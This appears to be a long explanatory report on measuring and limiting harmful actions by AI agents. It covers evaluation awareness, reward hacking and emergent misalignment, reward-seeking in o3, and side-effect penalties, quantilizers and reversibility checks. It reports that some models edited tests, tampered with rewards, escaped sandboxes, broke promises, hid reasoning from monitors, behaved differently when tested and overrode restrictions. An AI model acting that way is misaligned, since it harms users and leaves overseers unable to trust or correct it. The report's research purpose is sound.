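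The best public evidence on exposure is how quickly the tasks that agents can handle are getting longer. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

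Suppose, as an illustration, that the number of tasks stays the same and the harm a bad act can do grows in proportion to the time horizon. The time horizon grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, or almost exactly a year. A tenfold fall in the rate of harmful acts would then keep total harm at or below its starting level for about a year.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and one that spends 27 hours on a mathematical proof may have no access to anything valuable. On the other hand, the number of tasks is also growing, and people often give agents wider access along with longer work. A time horizon is also the length of task a model can complete half the time, which may differ from the length of the tasks people give it.

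As tasks get longer, the share of tasks that involve a harmful action can rise even if the rate per response stays the same. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, and in September it gave the same ceiling for Mythos 5.1's workarounds. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show whether the true rate rose or fell. Suppose it was exactly 0.01% and each response carried an independent risk. A task of 50 responses would then involve a workaround about 0.5% of the time, and a task of 500 responses about 5% of the time.

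### Why nobody can fill in the formula

Working out whether total harm has risen or fallen requires all three quantities for an old model and a new one, measured on the same kind of work. All three are missing, each for a different reason.

The tests measure how often a model takes harmful actions in situations that encourage them, but not how often those situations arise in real work. Anthropic admits that it does not know how common the conditions in its hacking exercise, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, are in ordinary use. Mythos 5.1's rate of 33% would mean severe harm in about one task in 30,000 if one task in 10,000 were like that exercise, but in about one in 300 if one task in 100 were.

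Severity is even harder to measure than frequency. In its coding test, Anthropic had an AI judge rate the reach of each destructive act from 0 to 10. These ratings can show that Mythos 5's acts were worse than Opus 4.8's, but an act that scores 6 does not necessarily do twice as much harm as one that scores 3. Without a common unit such as money or hours of lost work, researchers cannot multiply severity by frequency to estimate total harm.

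The number of uses can be counted in principle, but a useful count would have to separate tasks by how much access the agent had, because a million document summaries carry less risk than a thousand changes to live databases. There are signs that agents' contribution inside the companies is growing quickly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR that AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. But that estimate measures output, so it is little help in judging how often an agent could do serious harm.

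Developers therefore have to judge the overall risk without calculating it. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. But he calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the total.

### When a model suspects a test

Every rate so far, apart from the ones from monitoring real use, comes from a situation that someone constructed, so evaluation awareness could distort any of them. The figures for it vary enormously, partly because researchers measure it in different ways:

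| Model | How researchers measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Signs in the model's internal activity that it privately considered being tested, across Anthropic's main behavioural tests | About 29% of transcripts |
| Mythos 5 | Mentions of being tested, in AISI's more realistic sabotage tests | Never when starting fresh, and 1.3% of the time when continuing a record |
| Mythos 5 | Telling real sessions from imitations when asked, in pairs where guessing would give 50% | 84% correct |
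| Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation, in an AISI test | 96% of cases |

The last figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The awareness figures of 29% in April and 96% in November are not comparable, because the tests and detection methods were both different. However, Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

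A model may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't mention one. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned a test in AISI's sabotage scenarios, but when asked to pick the real session from a pair, it was right more often than Mythos Preview (72%) or Opus 4.8 (78%).

Test awareness could make a model's measured rate of harmful actions much lower than its real rate. Suppose a model would use outside credentials in 39% of real cases but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test 29% of the time, it would score about 28%, which is not far from its real rate. If it suspected a test 92% of the time, it would score 3.1%, the same as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox, without having improved. There is no evidence that this is what happened with Mythos 5.2, but when awareness is very high, a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is careful or only behaves well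 when it suspects a test.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real life. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, every model that did severe harm had first said it believed something about the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

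The belief that its surroundings were fake is a weak excuse for Mythos 5, which had concluded the same about the real internet. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved partly because they reached this conclusion less often. When they did reach it, they were also less likely to do severe harm, which would be a gain in restraint even if they were right every time.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being evaluated. Leike's experience with Opus 4.5 supports the training explanation, since the model became less misaligned as it also became less aware of tests. But that was an older model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the main limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness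 may be more common than the company believes.

Monitoring real work avoids much of this problem, because a model doing an ordinary job has less reason to suspect a test. But monitors can miss harmful acts that a model hides. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the rate of detected harmful acts could fall partly because models have become better at hiding them.

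## Whether training for results produces the behaviour

Many researchers suspect that agents learn to cross limits during reinforcement learning, when developers score them on results. If rewarding finished tasks makes a model disregard everything else, more training of this kind will keep producing the behaviour, no matter how many individual cases developers correct. If the cause is instead flawed scoring of particular tasks, better scoring may remove it.

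### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose developers train a coding agent to repair faulty programs. An attempt scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The agent usually tries to repair the program, but in one attempt out of a hundred it edits the tests instead, which always scores 1. The developers have forbidden this, but the scorer doesn't check for it.

In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes how often the agent does something in proportion to how well it scores. The share of attempts in which the agent edits the tests then depends on how often an honest repair succeeds:

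| Rounds of training | Honest repair works 90% of the time | Works 20% of the time | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 86% | 100% |

The shortcut barely spreads on an easy task, where it has little advantage, but it takes over within a few rounds on a hard one. On an impossible task, only the shortcut ever scores. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. A scorer that caught every edit would eliminate the shortcut, but one that caught half would only slow its spread, because editing would still work 50% of the time and repairing only 20%.

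A more capable agent succeeds honestly more often, which moves it towards the left of the table. But it also finds more shortcuts, and developers give it harder tasks, both of which move it back to the right.

So far the agent has only learned to edit tests. It might also learn something broader, such as that stated limits matter less than the score, or that working out what the scorer checks is useful. The agent would get the same score on this task whichever of these lessons it learned, but it would behave very differently on other tasks.

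### Early measurements

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured parts of this process in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), before language-model agents were in wide use. They trained systems in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. In each setting they defined a *true reward*, meaning what they wanted, but trained the systems on flawed proxies for it, nine in all. They then made the systems more powerful, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

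The larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning, which is a reason to doubt that failures will appear first in weak models.

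The other four proxies caused no such drop. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more points. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives go wrong.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model against an imperfect scorer. The scorer was a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the *gold reward*. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and optimised a language model against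 each smaller model.

As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The curves were:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

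Here d is the distance between the optimised model and the original, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold reward of 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

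Larger reward models gave better results, and both numbers changed smoothly with their size, though in reinforcement learning α stayed about the same while β shrank. A larger reward model therefore lets developers optimise further before the true result starts to get worse, but doesn't prevent the decline. More training data for the reward model also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model, so doing without one doesn't avoid the problem.

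The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This conflicts with the rule that a more capable system does more damage under the same flawed objective. But Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes, and a model that writes single answers has fewer ways to exploit a scorer than an agent with tools.

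### From cheating to other misconduct

These experiments measured damage on the task the system was trained for. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned reward hacking in the company's real training environments then became misaligned more broadly. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because no one trained the models on the broader misconduct.

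Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more extreme experiment, published in August. The company deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

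Anthropic also tested this model in its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Claude models never did. Before the special training, the same model did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations, so the training is the most likely cause.

This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce serious misconduct elsewhere, but the share of exploitable environments was unusually high. All 80 were exploitable, whereas a review of Anthropic's normal training mix in the spring flagged just over 10% of environments, some of which were merely broken or misconfigured.

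Milder versions of the problem did appear in normal training. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also inflated a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month to overhaul them, but some flawed ones stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic concludes that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment, but that cheating in training is not the only cause.

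### When a model sides with its grader

A model that aims only to satisfy its grader looks the same as a well-behaved model as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To distinguish them, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about their grader. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour.

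The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions of them. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have treated them as false or identified the prompt as a test.

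They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
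|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty had come to depend largely on what it thought would score well. When it thought the grader wanted honesty, it kept its word more often than the early version, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Before the researchers trained it on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case. A test that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

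Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, while the influence of those three changed much less relative to one another. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. However, on two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

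Models that had learned to cheat by rewriting tests were also more reward-seeking. In one coding test, the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points on average depending on its beliefs about the grader, and by 86 points after it had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is a reason not to assume the o3 result generalises, though Højmark and colleagues had warned that a poor set-up could also produce a negative result on a new model.

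Other evidence supports the o3 result. OpenAI found that as training for capability continued, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further and tried to fool an examiner they had imagined.

### Why some habits win

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, tries to explain why some traits become more common in training. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can test explanations that have so far been mostly verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments with different training set-ups and models.

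*Physics of RL* proposes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets up to 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a strategy that works on all of them, such as reward-seeking, gets up to 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick gets at most 10 rounds and the general strategy still gets up to 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

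But doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy. If every task rewards exactly what they intended, this strategy scores as well as reward-seeking, and training on the scores alone favours neither. Flawed tasks make the scores differ. Suppose both strategies always succeed on correctly scored tasks, only reward-seeking succeeds on flawed ones, and 1% of attempts use reward-seeking at the start. In the simplified training described earlier, reward-seeking accounts for about 66% of attempts after 50 rounds if 10% of tasks are flawed, but only about 1.6% if 1% are flawed.

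Cleaning up the training tasks could therefore help a great deal, but it may not help much once a model is already reward-seeking. Such a model earns full marks on correctly scored tasks, so training has nothing to correct.

### What Anthropic found in its own training

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single root cause. If rewarding results steadily encouraged this reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. But when Anthropic used a classifier to look for mild forms of it in the training of five models, the rate fell from 4.1% of training episodes to 2.1% for Mythos Preview and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5. It stayed between about 2.5% and 3% for the other three.

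This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which more reinforcement learning always makes matters worse. But if the habit stayed level, training also failed to remove it. In about 42% of flagged episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing, as one would expect of a model that attends to its scorer. The classifier also counted only cases where the model recognised a constraint and argued its way past it, so it would miss a model that had learned to ignore constraints without arguing.

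Anthropic found a possible source for Mythos 5's habit of excusing harm by calling its surroundings simulated. The model had done this in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in computer tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. It guessed passwords, invented data and reset other people's accounts. The websites in those tasks really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume the same whenever it was unsure. The behaviour still became less common during training, but it remained more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

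The most useful result came from adding *alignment environments*, training tasks that teach a model where to stop. In one kind, Anthropic takes an ordinary task and makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, continued with more of these environments, and compared the result with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning in simulated tests averaged:

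| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | About 5.2 |
| Released model | About 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | About 2.8 |

Both branches improved after further reinforcement learning, so this kind of training does not inevitably make a model worse. What developers reward appears to matter more than whether they reward results at all. The alignment environments use the same mechanism that spreads a shortcut, but they reward the model for stopping.

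Højmark and colleagues caution that a reward-seeking model might learn from such tasks only that graders sometimes reward stopping, and then carry on as before when it thinks nobody is grading. Anthropic measured the improvement in scenarios it had not used for training, so the restraint carried over to some new situations. But those scenarios were also tests, and a model that behaved well only for a grader could have done well in them.

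When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it made one version of the model with early forms of these environments and one without. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

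### Narrower models and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues for a bigger change than repairing individual environments. He thinks the recent break-ins reveal "distorted intelligence" rather than overly advanced models. He says developers repeatedly retrain one enormous model to score well at coding, legal work or mathematics. Each round adds abilities but may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he accepts that nobody can be sure of this. He would use simpler metrics that are harder to game and confine models to clearly defined domains.

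Experiments on emergent misalignment give this proposal some support. If cheating on code makes a model behave worse at unrelated work, a separate model for legal work would not pick up the habit. The hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking also suggests that narrower training might produce less of it.

But a narrow model could still learn shortcuts within its own domain, and one confined to coding could still delete a company's database. The traffic controller that stopped a car on the ramp had a single job and a very simple metric. A simple metric is easier to check, but it also tends to leave out more of what people care about, and such omissions cause the damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

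The main objection to confining models is that it gives up the generality people pay for. Someone who asks an agent to sort out a disputed invoice may need it to read the contract, search the emails, correct the billing software and write to the customer. Separate models could each do one part, but someone would have to divide up the work and pass information between them, which is much of what the user wanted to avoid. A developer that sold only narrow models would probably lose such users to a competitor with more general ones.

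Acemoglu calls it more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. Developers could keep one general model and limit what each application does with it. This would sacrifice less generality, but the general model would still have gone through the training he blames for the distortion.

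## Whether side effects can be limited without losing the capability

Developers can give an agent a reason to disturb its surroundings as little as possible without limiting its abilities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

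A designer could subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every accident. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising disruption in general. They thought one penalty might serve many tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to their liking.

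### Penalising change

An *impact penalty* reduces an agent's reward according to how much it changes:

penalised reward = task reward − weight × change from a baseline

A side-effect penalty is based on how the world differs from a *baseline*, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why this penalty needs to be weighted against the reward for the task. Walking through a vase saves a robot only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to make it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. Banning all irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the robot from making the omelette.

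Their measure of change, *relative reachability*, is based on which states the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already in it, lower the more steps it takes to get there, and 0 if the agent can never get there.

change = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

For example, two vases that can each be intact or broken have four possible states. If we ignore the number of steps, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, a change of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, a change of 0.75. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state would give the same score for one broken vase as for a hundred.

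Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not have to pursue. It then measures how much each action would change the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

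penalised reward = task reward − weight × penalty ÷ total value attainable after doing nothing

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for carrying the box straight through the vase and 0.95 for taking the longer route around it. All the values are invented, and for simplicity each route counts as a single action.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Straight through | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase upright | 10 | 0 | 10 |
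| Water the flowers in it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the floor dry | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Get back to the charger | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 26 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's options are worth:

- straight through: 1 − 0.67 × 26/40 ≈ 0.56
- go round: 0.95 − 0.67 × 1/40 ≈ 0.93
- do nothing: 0

The robot goes around the vase. It would break the vase if the side-effect penalty had a weight below 0.08, and it would not move if the weight were above 38.

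A designer might not think to include the three goals here that concern the vase or the floor. But Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, and as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, so even an irrelevant goal can reveal the damage.

The penalty also counts gains in ability. An agent that disables its off switch is penalised because it becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. This directly opposes instrumental convergence, because the penalty is largest for means that serve many different goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes people would welcome.

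### Choosing the baseline

An obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the state of the world when the agent started, but measuring from there includes changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either kind of penalty took the dish off the belt. An office agent with the same baseline might stop employees from deleting their own files.

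The designer can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi problem but creates another. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent keeps receiving a penalty for it. Some agents therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

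Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. With this baseline and an adjustment for delayed effects, both penalties passed these tests. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that this baseline also removes the agent's incentive to undo harmful effects of its own actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

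Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering will crash, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy working. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the penalty compares the outcome with a baseline in which the agent does nothing and the car crashes.

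A side-effect penalty becomes harder to set as an agent gets better at prediction. An agent that predicts in great detail might foresee that any movement will alter next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues expect that an agent penalized for all such changes would do nothing, and lowering the penalty's weight until it acts could allow real harm. Making the agent worse at prediction would not help, because it has to foresee harm to avoid it. The penalty therefore has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, which requires some of the information about people's values that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

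### Results in games and with language models

Turner and colleagues first tried their method in five tiny grid worlds, with tests such as not pushing a crate into a corner and not disabling an off switch. An agent without the penalty failed three of the five tests. An agent with the penalty and a perfect model of its surroundings passed all five, but one that had to learn without a model failed the off-switch test. The learning agent never finished its task when the penalty's weight was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the net reward for finishing was 1 minus the weight, which was negative.

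A harder test came from SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. The agent has to create or remove certain cells and should leave the green ones alone, although its reward doesn't mention them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from the agent's random exploration. Compared with the same training without a penalty, they found:

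| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Creating cells, with more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% |

In separate runs on the easy version, the agent kept 98% of the reward while causing just over half the side effects. This suggests that an agent can sometimes become more careful while losing almost no reward. But the researchers tested their agents on the levels they had trained on. When they raised the weight on side effects far enough, the agent also stopped moving.

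*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the idea to language-model agents. Several weaker models, each with a different concern such as honesty or fairness, score every action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default action.

The method also adjusts the weight as the agent works. With a target of one violation in ten steps, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the two balance at the target rate. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, this gave:

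| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The first large reduction in violations caused no measurable loss. Reducing them to about 6% lowered the reward by roughly a quarter, though results varied a lot between the ten runs. In a test on software repairs, with an agent that sometimes acted against its user, a 5% target halved the share of problems solved.

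This method controls how often violations happen in the long run. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, for example, raising the weight afterwards does not undo the loss. The method also needs a default action that is always safe, and someone has to find out after each step whether the agent did harm.

### Quantilizers

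Another approach is to stop the agent from looking for the best action. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, though only among actions that a person might take.

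This limits the expected harm even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm it does.

1. The actions that remain have a total probability of q. Scaling them up to 1 gives each a probability of p(a)/q, and every discarded action gets 0. No action's probability is therefore higher than p(a)/q.
2. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times c(a), so it is at most the sum of p(a) × c(a)/q.
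3. That sum is 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of ordinary attempts, so its expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose that one in a million ordinary attempts to free disk space destroys photographs that the user values at $10,000, an average loss of one cent per attempt. If attempts are scored only by gigabytes freed, and the destructive one frees the most, it ranks first. The top 1% contains 10,000 of every million attempts, so the quantilizer picks the destructive one once in 10,000 times, for an average loss of $1. A maximiser choosing from the same million attempts would delete the photographs every time.

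The bound limits brilliant actions as much as disastrous ones. A plan that people would come up with once in a billion attempts has at most a one in ten million chance of being selected, even if it would cure cancer. A quantilizer can reliably match very good human work, but it will rarely do things no person would have thought of, and those are much of the reason for wanting a superhuman system. According to MIRI, no other strategy that limits harm in this way does better.

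Repeated choices weaken the protection quickly. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence of three steps can become a million (100³) times as likely. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, the bound is useless. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this but requires a trustworthy distribution of such plans.

Developers can approximate a quantilizer with best-of-n, in which a model writes several answers and a scorer picks the best one. If the scorer picks from 100 answers, a harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among them, so it is at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the model wrote a single answer. This works only if the model that writes the answers behaves like an ordinary person, and reinforcement learning can change that. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one writer says that how to train a quantilizer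 is an open problem.

### How much optimisation is safe

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about moderation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their other theorems concern an agent that fully maximises a flawed proxy. In Theorem 3 the agent begins with an even random choice among the best uninformed policies, those that need no knowledge of the environment or the designer. It then changes the probabilities of these policies to maximise

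pressure × expected proxy score − KL(new probabilities ‖ starting probabilities)

The second term penalises moving away from the starting point, so at low pressure the agent stays close to it.

The theorem holds for any limit above zero on how much information the proxy carries about the designer's preferences. Within that limit, there is always some proxy and some level of pressure that give a better average result than the uninformed policies, provided those policies do not always turn out equally good.

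In a hypothetical example, an agent has 1,000 plans. The rule multiplies each plan's probability by e^(pressure × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

- 899 ordinary plans have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5.
- 100 good plans have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8.
- One plan exploits a loophole and has a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −1.

| Pressure | Average proxy score | Average true value |
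|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.26 |

At first the agent mostly shifts towards the good plans, because there are a hundred of them. As the pressure rises, it comes to choose the single loophole instead.

Theorem 3 shows that a safe and useful level of pressure exists, but it does not give that level, a way to find it or the size of the benefit. It also shows only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one a developer has. In the table, the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall, so a developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in their experiments because they had a gold reward to compare with the proxy. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent's capability also limits its value, and they call reducing the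 risk without this loss an important open problem.

### Permissions, confirmation and the option to fail

Many limits on today's agents work from outside the model, by controlling which of its actions take effect. Some of them developed from the same early work as impact penalties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces programs that check an agent's tool calls before they run back to the early penalties for making states unreachable.

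These programs need information about which actions can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, which a developer can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which may be permanent. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that scores how far a tool call can be undone and blocks calls that score too low. An action with an exact reverse keeps its full score. If someone can only compensate for an action, its score falls by the share that is permanently lost, so a refund minus a 10% fee would keep 90% of the score. Actions with effects outside the system score zero, as do actions that were reversible only under a condition that no longer holds. For example, a company can undo the deletion of a storage volume only if it has a separate backup, which PocketOS did not have.

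*Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a method that records in advance how reversible each tool's effects are. A fixed program uses these records to classify each call without consulting a model, so an agent's reasoning can't mislead the check the way Mythos 5's misled a monitor. But people still have to write and review the records, and they can misjudge a tool.

Asking users to confirm only the actions that can't be undone takes much less of their time. Suppose a task takes 200 actions, of which 150 only read information, 45 can be undone and 5 are permanent. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, approving every action takes about 67 minutes, while approving only the permanent ones takes less than two. Users are also more likely to read each request when there are five than when there are 200.

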